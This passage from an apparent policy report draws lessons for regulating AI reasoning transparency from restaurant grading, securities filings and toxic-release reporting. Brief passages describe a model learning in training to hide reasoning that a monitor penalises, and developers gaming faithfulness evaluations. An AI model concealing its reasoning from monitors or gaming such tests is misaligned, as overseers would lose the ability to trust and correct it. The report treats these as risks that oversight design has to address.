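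Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal, under the same title. They maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison. This could happen if, for example, restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches.

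Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed benefit appeared in full across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 or so restaurants in Los Angeles. The decline had begun in 1994. The outbreak explains all of this much better than the grades do. Jin and Leslie accepted that estimates from the corrected model were "more trustworthy" and that media attention and political pressure might have affected the results.

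The Seattle trial had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in illness if there was one. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, it found no evidence of a health benefit. It could have missed a small benefit, but the 20 percent figure is no longer reliable.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine two other findings from 2003. Inspection scores in Los Angeles rose by 4.4 points out of 100 where grades were mandatory. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C.

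### Customers notice the letter

New York provides stronger evidence that the letter affects a restaurant's business. *What a Difference a Grade Makes* (Silver, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 15,000 restaurants there for 28 months. Compared with a B, an A raised revenue and made closure less likely, while a C lowered revenue and made closure more likely. The study controlled for how well each restaurant complied with the food safety rules, so the difference seems to come from the letter itself rather than from customers noticing poor hygiene.

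Grading does not seem to have made people eat out more. In 2012 Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced that restaurant sales had risen by $800 million, or 9.3 percent, since grading began. But *What are the Financial Implications of Public Quality Disclosure?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2017) compared graded restaurants with ungraded businesses and found no average effect on revenue across the city. Diners apparently moved their spending from restaurants with worse grades to those with better ones.

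Meltzer and colleagues also found that the average first-visit hygiene score worsened by about 2.5 points when grading began, then improved by about 1.5 points every quarter. Ho, who studied roughly the first 18 months, had found that scores were, if anything, getting worse. The later result probably deserves more weight because it drew on records of every graded restaurant, while Ho's public file left out those that had closed. Fines also fell, but that is weak evidence of cleaner kitchens because in January 2011 the city stopped fining restaurants that earned an A at inspection.

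An A therefore brought in customers and saved money, so owners had reason to want one whether or not their kitchens deserved it. Where posting is voluntary, many restaurants don't post their grades. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to take part in grading from 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade online. In the ideal market that Grossman and Milgrom described, nearly all of those inspections would have led to one.

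### Letters that tell diners little

Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concentrated on San Diego and New York, where grading had failed in opposite ways.

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Of the 8,941 restaurants there with a grade in November 2011, eight had a B, none had a C, and the rest had an A. The scores give reason to doubt that sixty years of grading had made the kitchens excellent. Inspectors had given 703 establishments exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and had given only two an 89.

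The underlying scores were more useful than the letters, because the county gave nearly every restaurant the same letter. A restaurant's score on one visit explained about a quarter of the variation in scores on the next. Restaurants that scored 95 or more had an 80 percent chance of doing so on the next visit, compared with 47 percent for those that scored below 95. Ho suggests raising the threshold for an A to 95. A law that certified AI models as "readable" or "not readable" could lose information in the same way, and publishing the underlying scores would avoid that.

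New York's letter grades varied much more, with about 61 percent of the restaurants inspected each month getting an A. But a restaurant's first-visit score explained less than 2 percent of the variation in its next first-visit score. A restaurant that scored in the A range had a 37 percent chance of doing so again at its next first visit, compared with a 20 percent chance of an A-range score for a restaurant in the C range. The effect on revenue and closures is therefore rather troubling, since some restaurants must have lost customers because of an unlucky visit or a strict inspector.

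New York's inspectors differed in how many points they gave. In 2009 the city's auditors looked at 67 inspectors who had each done more than 100 inspections in a year. Some gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50, even though the city was supposed to assign restaurants to them at random. Ho suspects the scoring sheet was too complicated. It listed 68 scored violations, against 48 in San Diego, and inspectors could give a plumbing fault anything from 2 to 28 points. Los Angeles used a simpler sheet like San Diego's, and its scores were similarly consistent. Ho acknowledges that this is only one possible explanation, and that testing it would take experiments with different sheets.

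Like restaurant inspectors, people who score a chain of thought for readability or faithfulness will sometimes disagree. A long, detailed scoring guide gives them more chances to disagree, even though it looks rigorous. A regulator could measure the disagreement in a small trial by having two evaluators score the same transcripts independently before the scores have any legal effect.

### Who produced the thirteens?

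In New York, 13 points earn an A and 14 earn a B. Ho found that 1,424 inspections scored 13 and 1,784 scored 14 before grading began. Afterwards, 3,923 scored 13 and 1,416 scored 14. barfblog's *Are NYC health inspectors inflating restaurant grades?* reports that Ben Wellington, who teaches city planning, later counted three times as many restaurants at 13 as at 14.

This is bunching, as with Chile's yogurts, but the cause is probably different. A yogurt company can measure its sugar and aim for 9.9 grams. A restaurant owner can clean the kitchen before an inspection but can't know which faults the inspector will notice or how many points each will cost. Owners who cleaned up would therefore get a range of scores below 14, not mainly 13. But an inspector can see that the total has reached 13 and decide to overlook the next fault. Wellington thinks inspectors did this. A San Diego inspector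 told the *Los Angeles Times* about a similar practice in 1980, saying that some colleagues would give a B for an 89 but "I usually warn somebody at that point".

Appeals may also have contributed. New York restaurants can challenge their violations at a tribunal, and Meltzer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that restaurants with a B or C were much more likely to get their scores reduced there once grading began. As far as Ho could tell, the city replaced the old score with the new one in its data, so some scores recorded as 13 may originally have been higher.

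Leniency can be reasonable. Ho notes that a score of 14 on a first visit requires the city to do another full inspection. An inspector who rounds it down to 13 may be saving that time for a dirtier restaurant. But some cases have been plainly corrupt. In 1988 prosecutors charged 28 of New York's 70 inspectors with extortion, and in Los Angeles a camera recorded an inspector offering an A for $200.

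Inspectors may also become more lenient with restaurants they know. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020) links repeated contact between an inspector and a restaurant to higher grades, based on 336,208 inspections of 27,119 Los Angeles restaurants by 493 inspectors between 2000 and 2010. The county had worried about this from the start and had begun rotating inspectors in its 1998 reforms. Grades may rise because inspectors go easier on people they know, or because owners learn what a particular inspector looks for and fix only that, which would be gaming by the firm. They may also rise because a returning inspector gives useful advice and the kitchen really improves.

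The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Surprise visits make it harder for a restaurant to prepare but do nothing about a lenient inspector. Rotating inspectors helps with leniency, and Ho also recommends adjusting scores statistically so that a good score from a strict inspector counts for more. Another option would be to hide the running total from the inspector.

AI evaluation seems especially prone to leniency. Few developers build frontier models, and few people are qualified to examine them, so the same evaluators and developers would deal with each other repeatedly. Evaluators would know how a failing score might harm a developer, and the developer would often control their access to the model. A regulator could ask evaluators to rate passages of reasoning separately, without knowing which model produced them or how close that model was to the legal minimum.

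### Knowing when the inspector will come

Restaurants can game the grade themselves, most easily by cleaning up for an inspection they expect. A New York restaurant that misses an A on its initial inspection gets a second one, usually within about a month, and only the second score counts towards the grade. Mamoun's Falafel, a popular restaurant in Greenwich Village, scored 59, 16 and 27 violation points on three successive initial inspections, and 5, 9 and 26 on the re-inspections that followed. It therefore earned an A twice, despite initial scores in the C and B ranges. The improvement may have been real, but it was temporary, so someone eating there a few months later would not have benefited from it.

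A San Diego restaurant with a bad grade could order a new inspection for $142 an hour. Among 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90, half were back above 90 within about a week, and nearly a quarter within a day.

Ho proposes inspecting restaurants at random times. An inspector might come on any day in the year after the last visit, or within a shorter period for risky restaurants. Inspectors could also make shorter visits and check a few things at random, such as the temperature of three dishes. Restaurants would then have no time to tidy up during the inspection, and inspectors would have less room for judgement. Similarly, an AI regulator could draw samples from the model that customers are using, on dates the developer doesn't know. A test scheduled just before release is more like a New York reinspection, because the developer can prepare for it.

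Other tactics kept diners from seeing a letter grade. New York restaurants due a B or C could post a "Grade Pending" card until their tribunal hearing, and most did. In December 2011 almost none of the restaurants that had just earned a B or C were displaying that grade. The *New York Daily News* found a very simple form of scope avoidance: several pizzerias, a bagel shop and a Dunkin' Donuts had registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city does not grade. One commenter on the *New York Times* website advised owners to leave an orange C card in direct sunlight, where it would fade in about a week.

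The second inspections also took up inspectors' time. Before grading, between 8 and 15 percent of New York's inspections were compliance visits, which followed up on restaurants that had failed with 28 points or more. After grading, that share fell below 5 percent. Inspectors were busy with reinspections instead, 58 percent of which were at restaurants that had scored in the B range. Grading therefore moved effort from the worst restaurants to disputes over whether a restaurant should get an A or a B.

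The loss may be smaller than these percentages suggest. The city planned to hire 20 more inspectors when grading began, and it started new inspection cycles sooner for restaurants with bad scores. If the scores are mostly noise, the restaurants in the C range may not have been much dirtier than the others. But every mandatory grading system that Ho examined had some form of reinspection, because restaurants demand a second chance when they can lose customers over a letter grade. AI developers would want a second chance too, and a regulator with few people able to examine a model could end up assigning them mostly to models that just miss the legal minimum.

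## Securities filings

American public companies must describe themselves every year in tens of thousands of words. These filings are a useful guide to how firms write when the law makes them explain themselves, since many interpretability readouts would also be prose.

### The 10-K and its readers

A company whose shares trade publicly must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts it on a free public database. The 10-K includes the accounts, a description of the business and management's discussion of the results. Since 2005 it has also had a section on risk factors, which lists what could go wrong. Outside auditors audit the accounts but not the list of risks.

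Few people seem to read a typical filing. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) cites a finding that investors download the average company's annual report from the SEC only about 28 times right after it appears, though some get it from services such as Bloomberg. Most shareholders therefore depend on intermediaries.

Lawyers also read the filings, because shareholders who think a company misled them can sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019) explains that under this rule courts find no duty to disclose a risk until the company has said enough to put it "in play". A specific remark can therefore create a liability that a vague one would not. In 1995 Congress gave companies a safe harbour, which protects a forecast that turns out wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" came with it. The risk section now supplies most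 of those statements, so it protects the company as well as informing investors.

### Why the reports doubled in length

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies for 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. It also became harder to read and more repetitive, with fewer names, dates and amounts per thousand words.

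One study of securities filings measured boilerplate by finding four-word phrases that at least 75 percent of companies used in the same year, then counting every word of any sentence that contained one. This method is crude, since an informative sentence can contain a stock phrase. By this measure, 29 percent of the median report was boilerplate, and the amount of boilerplate tripled over the period studied. Sentences that shared an eight-word phrase with the same company's previous report made up 67 percent of the text.

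They then used a program that groups words that tend to appear together, and settled on 150 topics. Three topics grew far more than the rest, each after a new rule:

| Topic | Words added to the median report | Rule | Boilerplate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment (what assets are worth now) | 4,317 | Accounting standard issued in 2006 | 36% |
| Internal controls (safeguards against errors and fraud in the accounts) | 2,216 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, applied from 2004 | 87% |
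| Risk factors | 2,093 | SEC requirement from 2005 | 29% |

The fourth-fastest-growing topic, customer accounts, added only 590 words. The growth of all three topics coincided with the rules, and foreign companies outside the SEC's rules wrote almost nothing about internal controls or risk factors before or after. Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for "virtually all" of the increase in length, which may be too strong. Their growth adds up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole, so these figures can't show whether the claim is right.

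The rule on risk factors most affected the companies with the least to report. Companies with volatile share prices wrote a lot about their risks even before 2005. Those with the steadiest prices added the most text afterwards, and their risk sections were more generic and repetitive. A rule that required an explanation from every AI system, however simple, would probably produce a lot of similar text.

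Regulators caused some of the boilerplate, because disclosures on internal controls closely follow the wording of the standard. They can also reduce it. After they allowed auditors to combine two reports into one in 2007, the median text on internal controls fell from about 3,900 words to 2,100.

### Evasion or caution?

Companies might write vaguely to hide bad news or to protect themselves in court. There is some evidence of hiding, since Dyer and colleagues found that companies reporting a loss used about two fewer specific terms per thousand words than similar profitable companies. But after adjusting for losses, size and other differences, the average company's text still lost more than 12 such terms per thousand words over the whole period, so bad results explain little of the trend.

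The legal explanation has stronger support. Congress and the SEC have both told companies to keep their warnings short and specific, yet *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), which draws on more than 500 judicial opinions from lawsuits over forecasts, found that judges were less likely to rule a company's warnings inadequate if they were longer and less specific. One judge praised Motorola's for "extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted warnings because they were "virtually identical" to ones that an appeals court had already approved. SEC staff, who review filings by industry, were also less likely to object to a risk section that resembled those of the company's competitors.

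These are correlations, and the court results cover only companies that shareholders sued. But companies have a plausible incentive to write broad warnings, because the most common reason judges gave for rejecting a company's warnings was that it had left out an important risk, and a broad warning leaves out less. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms said his firm keeps a database of risk disclosures, and of the SEC's comments on them, to help clients write their own.

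Legal caution can also make text more informative. Cohen and colleagues cite research by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits revised their warnings more from year to year, but left the old warnings in when the risk fell. Caution therefore seems to explain more of the boilerplate than evasion does, although readers have to get through the same text either way.

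A warning can mislead when it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Shareholders accused Facebook of this, and the Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. The lower courts remain split, according to *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). An AI developer could mislead in the same way by warning that a readout "may" be incomplete when its own tests have shown that it is.

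### News that nobody noticed

Long, repetitive reports can hide news that a company has disclosed. To see whether investors were missing such news, Cohen and colleagues compared the 10-Ks and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014 with each company's reports from a year earlier.

"Lazy Prices" measures the similarity of two texts in four ways. The Jaccard measure divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. Suppose a company writes "We expect demand to increase" one year and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" the next. The sentences share five of six words, so their similarity is 0.83. If the second sentence is instead "We expect weakness in sales", they share two of eight words and the similarity is 0.25. Of the other three measures, one accounts for how often each word appears, one counts the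 edits needed to turn one text into the other, and one adds up the changes that a word processor marks between them.

Every month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed least and betting against the group that had changed most. This earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month more than standard models of risk would predict, or up to 7 percent a year. When they compared only the risk-factor sections, the return was as high as 1.88 percent a month, though that estimate is less precise.

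The changes were usually bad news, with 86 percent negative in tone. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, then drifted for up to 18 months as the news emerged in other ways. For example, in its 10-K filed on 23 February 2010, the medical company Baxter mentioned its recall-prone Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the year before and warned of "substantial additional charges". The share price did not react. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported on tighter regulation of such pumps and then on a recall of Baxter's, and the shares lost more than 20 percent in about two weeks.

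Baxter is a hand-picked case, but download records also suggest that investors weren't paying attention. When more investors downloaded both the new report and the previous one, changes between the two predicted later returns less well. The profits from trading on these changes may have shrunk since 2014, because any fund can now run the same comparison.

The filings contained valuable information despite the boilerplate, and the repetition even helped readers who compared one year's filing with the next, because the changes stood out. Tables in a 10-K usually print last year's figures next to this year's, but the text doesn't show last year's wording. A regulator could easily require AI developers to mark what has changed since the last version of a safety document or interface description.

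### Writing for a machine

Investment funds increasingly rely on software to read companies' filings, and companies have noticed. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines how this changed what companies write. Their situation is the closest precedent for that of an AI developer whose model's reasoning will go to an automated monitor.

To find out which companies had many machine readers, Cao and colleagues used SEC records of which internet addresses downloaded each filing. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day or belonged to a known web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39 to 78 percent of all downloads. A program that downloads a filing may not analyse it, but five of the ten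 heaviest downloaders among large investors were hedge funds known for computerised trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Cao and colleagues predicted each report's machine readership from downloads of the company's earlier reports, so that the new report's wording could not affect the measure.

Companies whose filings were downloaded more often by machines formatted them in ways that software could handle more easily, for example by labelling tables properly. Downloads by people were not associated with this kind of formatting. This adaptation is harmless and probably useful.

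Companies also changed their words. Investors' programs often judge the tone of a report by counting negative words. For years the standard word list was a general one from Harvard, which suited finance badly because it treated routine accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the leading one for software. Its publication created a natural experiment because it affected some companies more than others. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, without avoiding words on the Harvard list in the same way.

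The data fit that prediction. Companies with many and few machine readers had moved in parallel until 2010, then diverged. For each standard deviation of extra machine readership, the share of words that the new list scores as negative fell by a further 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points, from an average of 1.63 percent. In a 40,000-word report, that is about 40 fewer negative words out of roughly 650. The Harvard list showed no matching fall. Among words that only the new list counts as negative, the ones companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged".

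Companies may have used these words less because they had less bad news after the financial crisis. In a later draft, Cao and colleagues adjusted for actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. The date is imprecise because a draft of the word list's paper had been public since 2009, though few researchers had cited it before 2011. The later draft also found that use of Harvard's negative words rose slightly in one version of the analysis, which suggests that writers were replacing listed words with synonyms, a form of gaming.

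The practice continued after machine readers became more capable. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that judges words in context instead of counting them. Companies whose investors had more AI expertise then reduced the share of sentences that BERT would score as negative, relative to other companies. This test is weaker than the first because it covers only one year after BERT's release and uses share ownership as a proxy for machine readership.

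Companies also responded to incentives, cutting negative words more when they were about to raise money and less in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. The word list became worse at predicting share returns after 2011. Gaming may have caused the decline, but published trading signals often weaken anyway as more investors use them.

Managers also seem to adapt their speech. Those whose companies' filings had more machine readers sounded more positive on investor calls, according to voice-analysis software, although this is only a correlation. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, received coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

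Newer evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (Ervine, 2025) describes a study by Keren Bar-Hava of 80 management discussions from 20 large companies between 2021 and 2024. The discussions looked increasingly tailored to algorithms, and companies with weak finances showed more signs of manipulating their tone. But chatbots scored the discussions. Two of them agreed closely, which shows that the scores are consistent but doesn't show that they measure manipulation.

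Cao and colleagues found modest effects, perhaps because a person has to choose the words in a filing and can be sued over them. Neither restraint applies to a model that has learned in training to hide what a monitor penalises. Publishing the monitor would make this gaming easier, so a regulator would do better to keep at least one monitor private and change it from time to time.

### Did the mandate help investors?

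Boilerplate and tone management reduce the value of filings, but investors still seem better off with mandatory disclosure. The best evidence comes from the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments, which extended disclosure requirements to the larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. Companies listed on stock exchanges had been subject to such requirements since 1934, but over-the-counter companies had largely escaped them.

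Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) compared the share prices of these companies with those of similar listed companies that the law did not affect. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than expected. They gained about another 3.5 percent around the time the companies announced that they had begun to comply. Greenstone and his coauthors conclude that the benefits to shareholders "substantially outweighed" the cost of complying.

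Some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders who had been profiting from secrecy, so the economy as a whole did not necessarily gain. The companies also had to publish financial statements checked by outside accountants, which are very different from a list of generic risks. The result is therefore good evidence for requiring independently checked figures, but weaker evidence for requiring explanations in prose.

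Risk sections can still be useful when they are specific. Research by Hope, Hu and Lu, which Dyer and colleagues cite, found that share prices responded more strongly to specific risk disclosures and that analysts judged companies' risks better when the disclosures were specific.

### What companies tell investors about AI

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. Many of these disclosures were generic or included little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

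Disclosure rose even faster among large companies. In the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 12 percent disclosed AI as a risk in 2023. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that the share had reached 72 percent, and PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reported 83 percent for 2025 as a whole. Yet only 2.7 percent of these companies' directors had disclosed expertise in AI.

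Companies were using more AI, so some of the increase must reflect real risks, but companies also copy each other's warnings. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* reports that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in one year. Either real risks or copying could explain that rise. Pomerantz (2026), a law firm that sues companies on behalf of shareholders, notes that 11 S&P 500 companies cited harm to their reputation from AI without explaining what might cause it. Pomerantz says such boilerplate does not qualify for the safe harbour, though the court decisions from 1996 to 2015 suggest that judges are often more forgiving.

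Enforcement has concentrated on false claims about what a company's AI can do. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through orders. Presto claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

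Investigators could check these claims by finding out who did the work. A warning that AI "may produce inaccurate results" is true of nearly every company that uses AI, so it gives investigators nothing to check. If regulators punish false specific statements about a readout but accept vague ones, AI developers will have good reason to be vague.

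## Toxic-release and greenhouse-gas reports

An American factory's toxic-release report must state how many pounds of each chemical left the site, whereas a company can fill its 10-K with warnings that commit it to nothing. But the factory calculates those amounts itself, often without taking any measurements. An AI developer reporting on the faithfulness of its own readouts would be in much the same position.

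### How the inventory works

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed a law on planning for chemical emergencies, with a last-minute requirement that manufacturers tell the public each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects these reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) recounts that neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in the requirement at the time, because publishing information seemed weak compared with legal limits and penalties.

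Each factory reports its releases of each chemical on a standard form, which lists air, water and land separately. Most of these releases are legal. The original rule covered manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The EPA later added hundreds of chemicals and industries such as metal mining and electricity. More than 21,000 sites now report.

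The law does not require factories to monitor their releases. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, a factory without suitable measurements must make "reasonable estimates". Many factories multiply the amount of material they use by an emissions factor, which is the average release per unit of material for that kind of process. If the factor were 2 pounds of solvent per tonne of paint, a factory that used 500 tonnes would report 1,000 pounds, whether or not its equipment leaked.

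Companies' first toxic-release reports provided new information, even though the figures were rough estimates. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. The total in their first reports was 2.7 billion pounds.

### How companies responded

The EPA first published toxic-release figures in 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Total reported releases fell by 37 percent between 1988 and 1993, and by another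 10 percent over the next five years.

It is not clear why the share prices fell. Konar's co-author, Mark Cohen, suggests in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) that investors may have expected clean-up costs or lost sales, or taken heavy pollution as a sign of bad management. Several studies of other bad news, such as oil spills and prosecutions, found that share prices fell by about as much as the expected penalties and clean-up would cost, with no further drop for a damaged reputation. Cohen therefore warns against assuming that a new disclosure programme will work because this one did.

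Several managers also told Cohen that they watched rivals' figures closely to see where their own company ranked. Newspapers and campaigners published lists of the top polluters, and Graham and Miller write that executives wanted above all to get off the list before the next one came out. This favoured quick fixes, such as new cleaning procedures and simple chemical substitutions, over redesigning products. Once factories had made the cheap changes, progress slowed.

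The lists ranked polluters by the weight of the chemicals they released, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that after the EPA expanded the list of chemicals, large firms cut their total emissions without significantly cutting the most harmful ones. Nationally, however, reported releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 percent between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7 percent for all listed chemicals. Still, a single faithfulness score averaged over many questions would give an AI developer the same incentive, since the developer could raise the average by improving on easy, harmless questions and not on dangerous ones.

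These companies faced other pressures besides disclosure. In 1990 Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollution. Three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in releases to water. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* attributes much of the reduction at oil refineries to ordinary regulation. But the shocking first totals helped get the 1990 law passed, so disclosure probably deserves some credit for what regulation achieved.

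### Reductions on paper

Half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 were only changes on paper, according to a telephone survey that asked factories why their numbers had changed, described in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998). A factory might, for example, call an activity "on-site recycling" one year and "in-process recovery" the next. It had to report the recycling but not the recovery, and the EPA's instructions did not define in-process recovery, so factories could decide for themselves what counted. An AI developer could similarly reclassify its failed faithfulness tests as invalid runs.

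Natan and Miller's figure is for waste, most of which factories recycle or treat instead of releasing, so it doesn't show that half of the 37 percent fall in releases was fake. Paper changes could also raise reported releases. When the paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold. Some of the early reductions may have come from factories replacing cautious estimates with real measurements, which makes a report more accurate without making the air cleaner.

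The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *EPA Toxic Release Inventory (Data Quality)* describes other odd patterns. Some factories' releases jumped or dropped by a factor of ten in otherwise steady series. In other cases, the same amount seemed to move from one reporting category to another.

Companies could also keep pollution outside the scope of their reports. A manufacturer could replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as toxic. Cohen points out that a company could also drop from the top of the list of polluters by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier, so that the subsidiary's pollution appeared under another name.

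### Air monitors and first digits

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, the political scientists de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) looked for ways to check the reports without visiting the factories. They first compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), they matched readings for 12 chemicals from more than 5,000 monitors with the reports of factories within 50 kilometres. Reported air emissions had fallen by 48 percent during the 1990s, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

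That mismatch is suspicious, but toxic air from other sources could explain part of it. In 1998 the EPA estimated that manufacturers and other large sources produced 24 percent of toxic air emissions, with vehicles and small businesses producing the rest. If the large sources really cut their emissions by 48 percent and nothing else changed, the total would fall by 0.24 × 0.48, or about 12 percent. A monitor beside a busy road might barely detect the drop.

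De Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many large sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the expected share of numbers beginning with 1 is log10(2), or 30.1 percent, and the share beginning with 9 is log10(1.111), or 4.6 percent. The pattern arises in data that range from very small numbers to very large ones. A release of 100 pounds has to double before its first digit changes from 1 to 2, but a release of 900 pounds has to grow by only 11 percent to reach 1,000, so more numbers begin with 1. People who make up figures tend not to reproduce this pattern, which is why accountants use the law to look for fraud.

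Pollution data may not follow Benford's law, so de Marchi and Hamilton first checked the concentrations measured by monitors. Where first digits became steadily rarer from 1 to 9 in those measurements, they expected a similar pattern in the factories' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not show it, so de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that factories were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

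An odd pattern of digits can't show which factories reported wrong numbers, whether those numbers were too high or too low, or whether the errors were deliberate. Heavy rounding could also produce such a pattern. The test misses some serious problems too. If every factory reported exactly half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because the law holds whatever unit the numbers are in.

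*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. It examined total releases at 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flooding. The share of totals starting with each digit was, on average, within about 0.35 percentage points of what Benford's law predicts. But the paper added all the chemicals together, which could easily hide a problem with one of them, such as lead.

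Reports of lead emissions seem to have become more accurate after the EPA introduced a stricter reporting rule in 2001. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found that the reports fitted Benford's law better after the change. This surprised them, because factories apparently became less likely to be audited and could expect smaller penalties for misreporting. They suggest that the rule made companies invest in better ways of tracking lead, and that the public had become more worried about it. If so, some of the earlier inaccuracy was probably carelessness, which a detailed reporting rule can reduce even when enforcement is weak.

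None of this would help much with a faithfulness score from 0 to 100, since Benford's law does not apply to numbers confined to such a narrow range. A regulator would have to repeat the measurement to check the score.

### A thousand pounds of chromium that wasn't there

Carelessness can also make a company look far worse than it is. In 2021, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, were mapping cancer risk from industrial air pollution when they noticed a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, whose reported emissions of chromium compounds had risen from 164 pounds in 2015 to 1,954 in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017. The EPA assumed that about a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen, which put the factory's 2017 emissions of it at over 1,100 pounds. But Boeing had told Oregon's regulator that the factory released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016.

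The lower number was right. Boeing had started to count all the chromium-containing material it bought, even though most of it ended up on aeroplanes or in the factory's filters. EPA staff had noticed the figures and contacted the factory, which said the data were accurate, and the agency apparently did not pursue the matter. Oregon's regulator had the right number because it makes companies show their calculations and then checks them.

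ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 factories that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29 percent said they had made errors. Some had typed a number in the wrong place or, like Boeing, confused what they bought with what they released. The reporters chose factories with alarming figures, which made them more likely to find overstatements, so 29 percent is not an estimate of the error rate across the whole inventory. Companies are also much more willing to correct a number that makes them look bad. There is some evidence of understatement elsewhere. In 2006 the EPA's inspector general found that emissions factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution in several industries.

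The EPA's software warns factories about likely mistakes in their reports, and its staff contact those with the largest releases or the biggest changes from the year before, as well as some that report identical amounts two years running. But a factory whose estimate is wrong by the same proportion every year would attract little attention. The agency has also surveyed factories in person, though EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes these surveys as voluntary and confidential. When the agency penalises a company, it is nearly always for failing to file a report, because an estimate is very hard to prove wrong without a measurement.

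For AI, Oregon's approach looks more useful than the EPA's. A regulator that received only a faithfulness score would have little chance of spotting a mistake like Boeing's. If it also received the test questions, raw outputs and scoring code, it could redo the calculation.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

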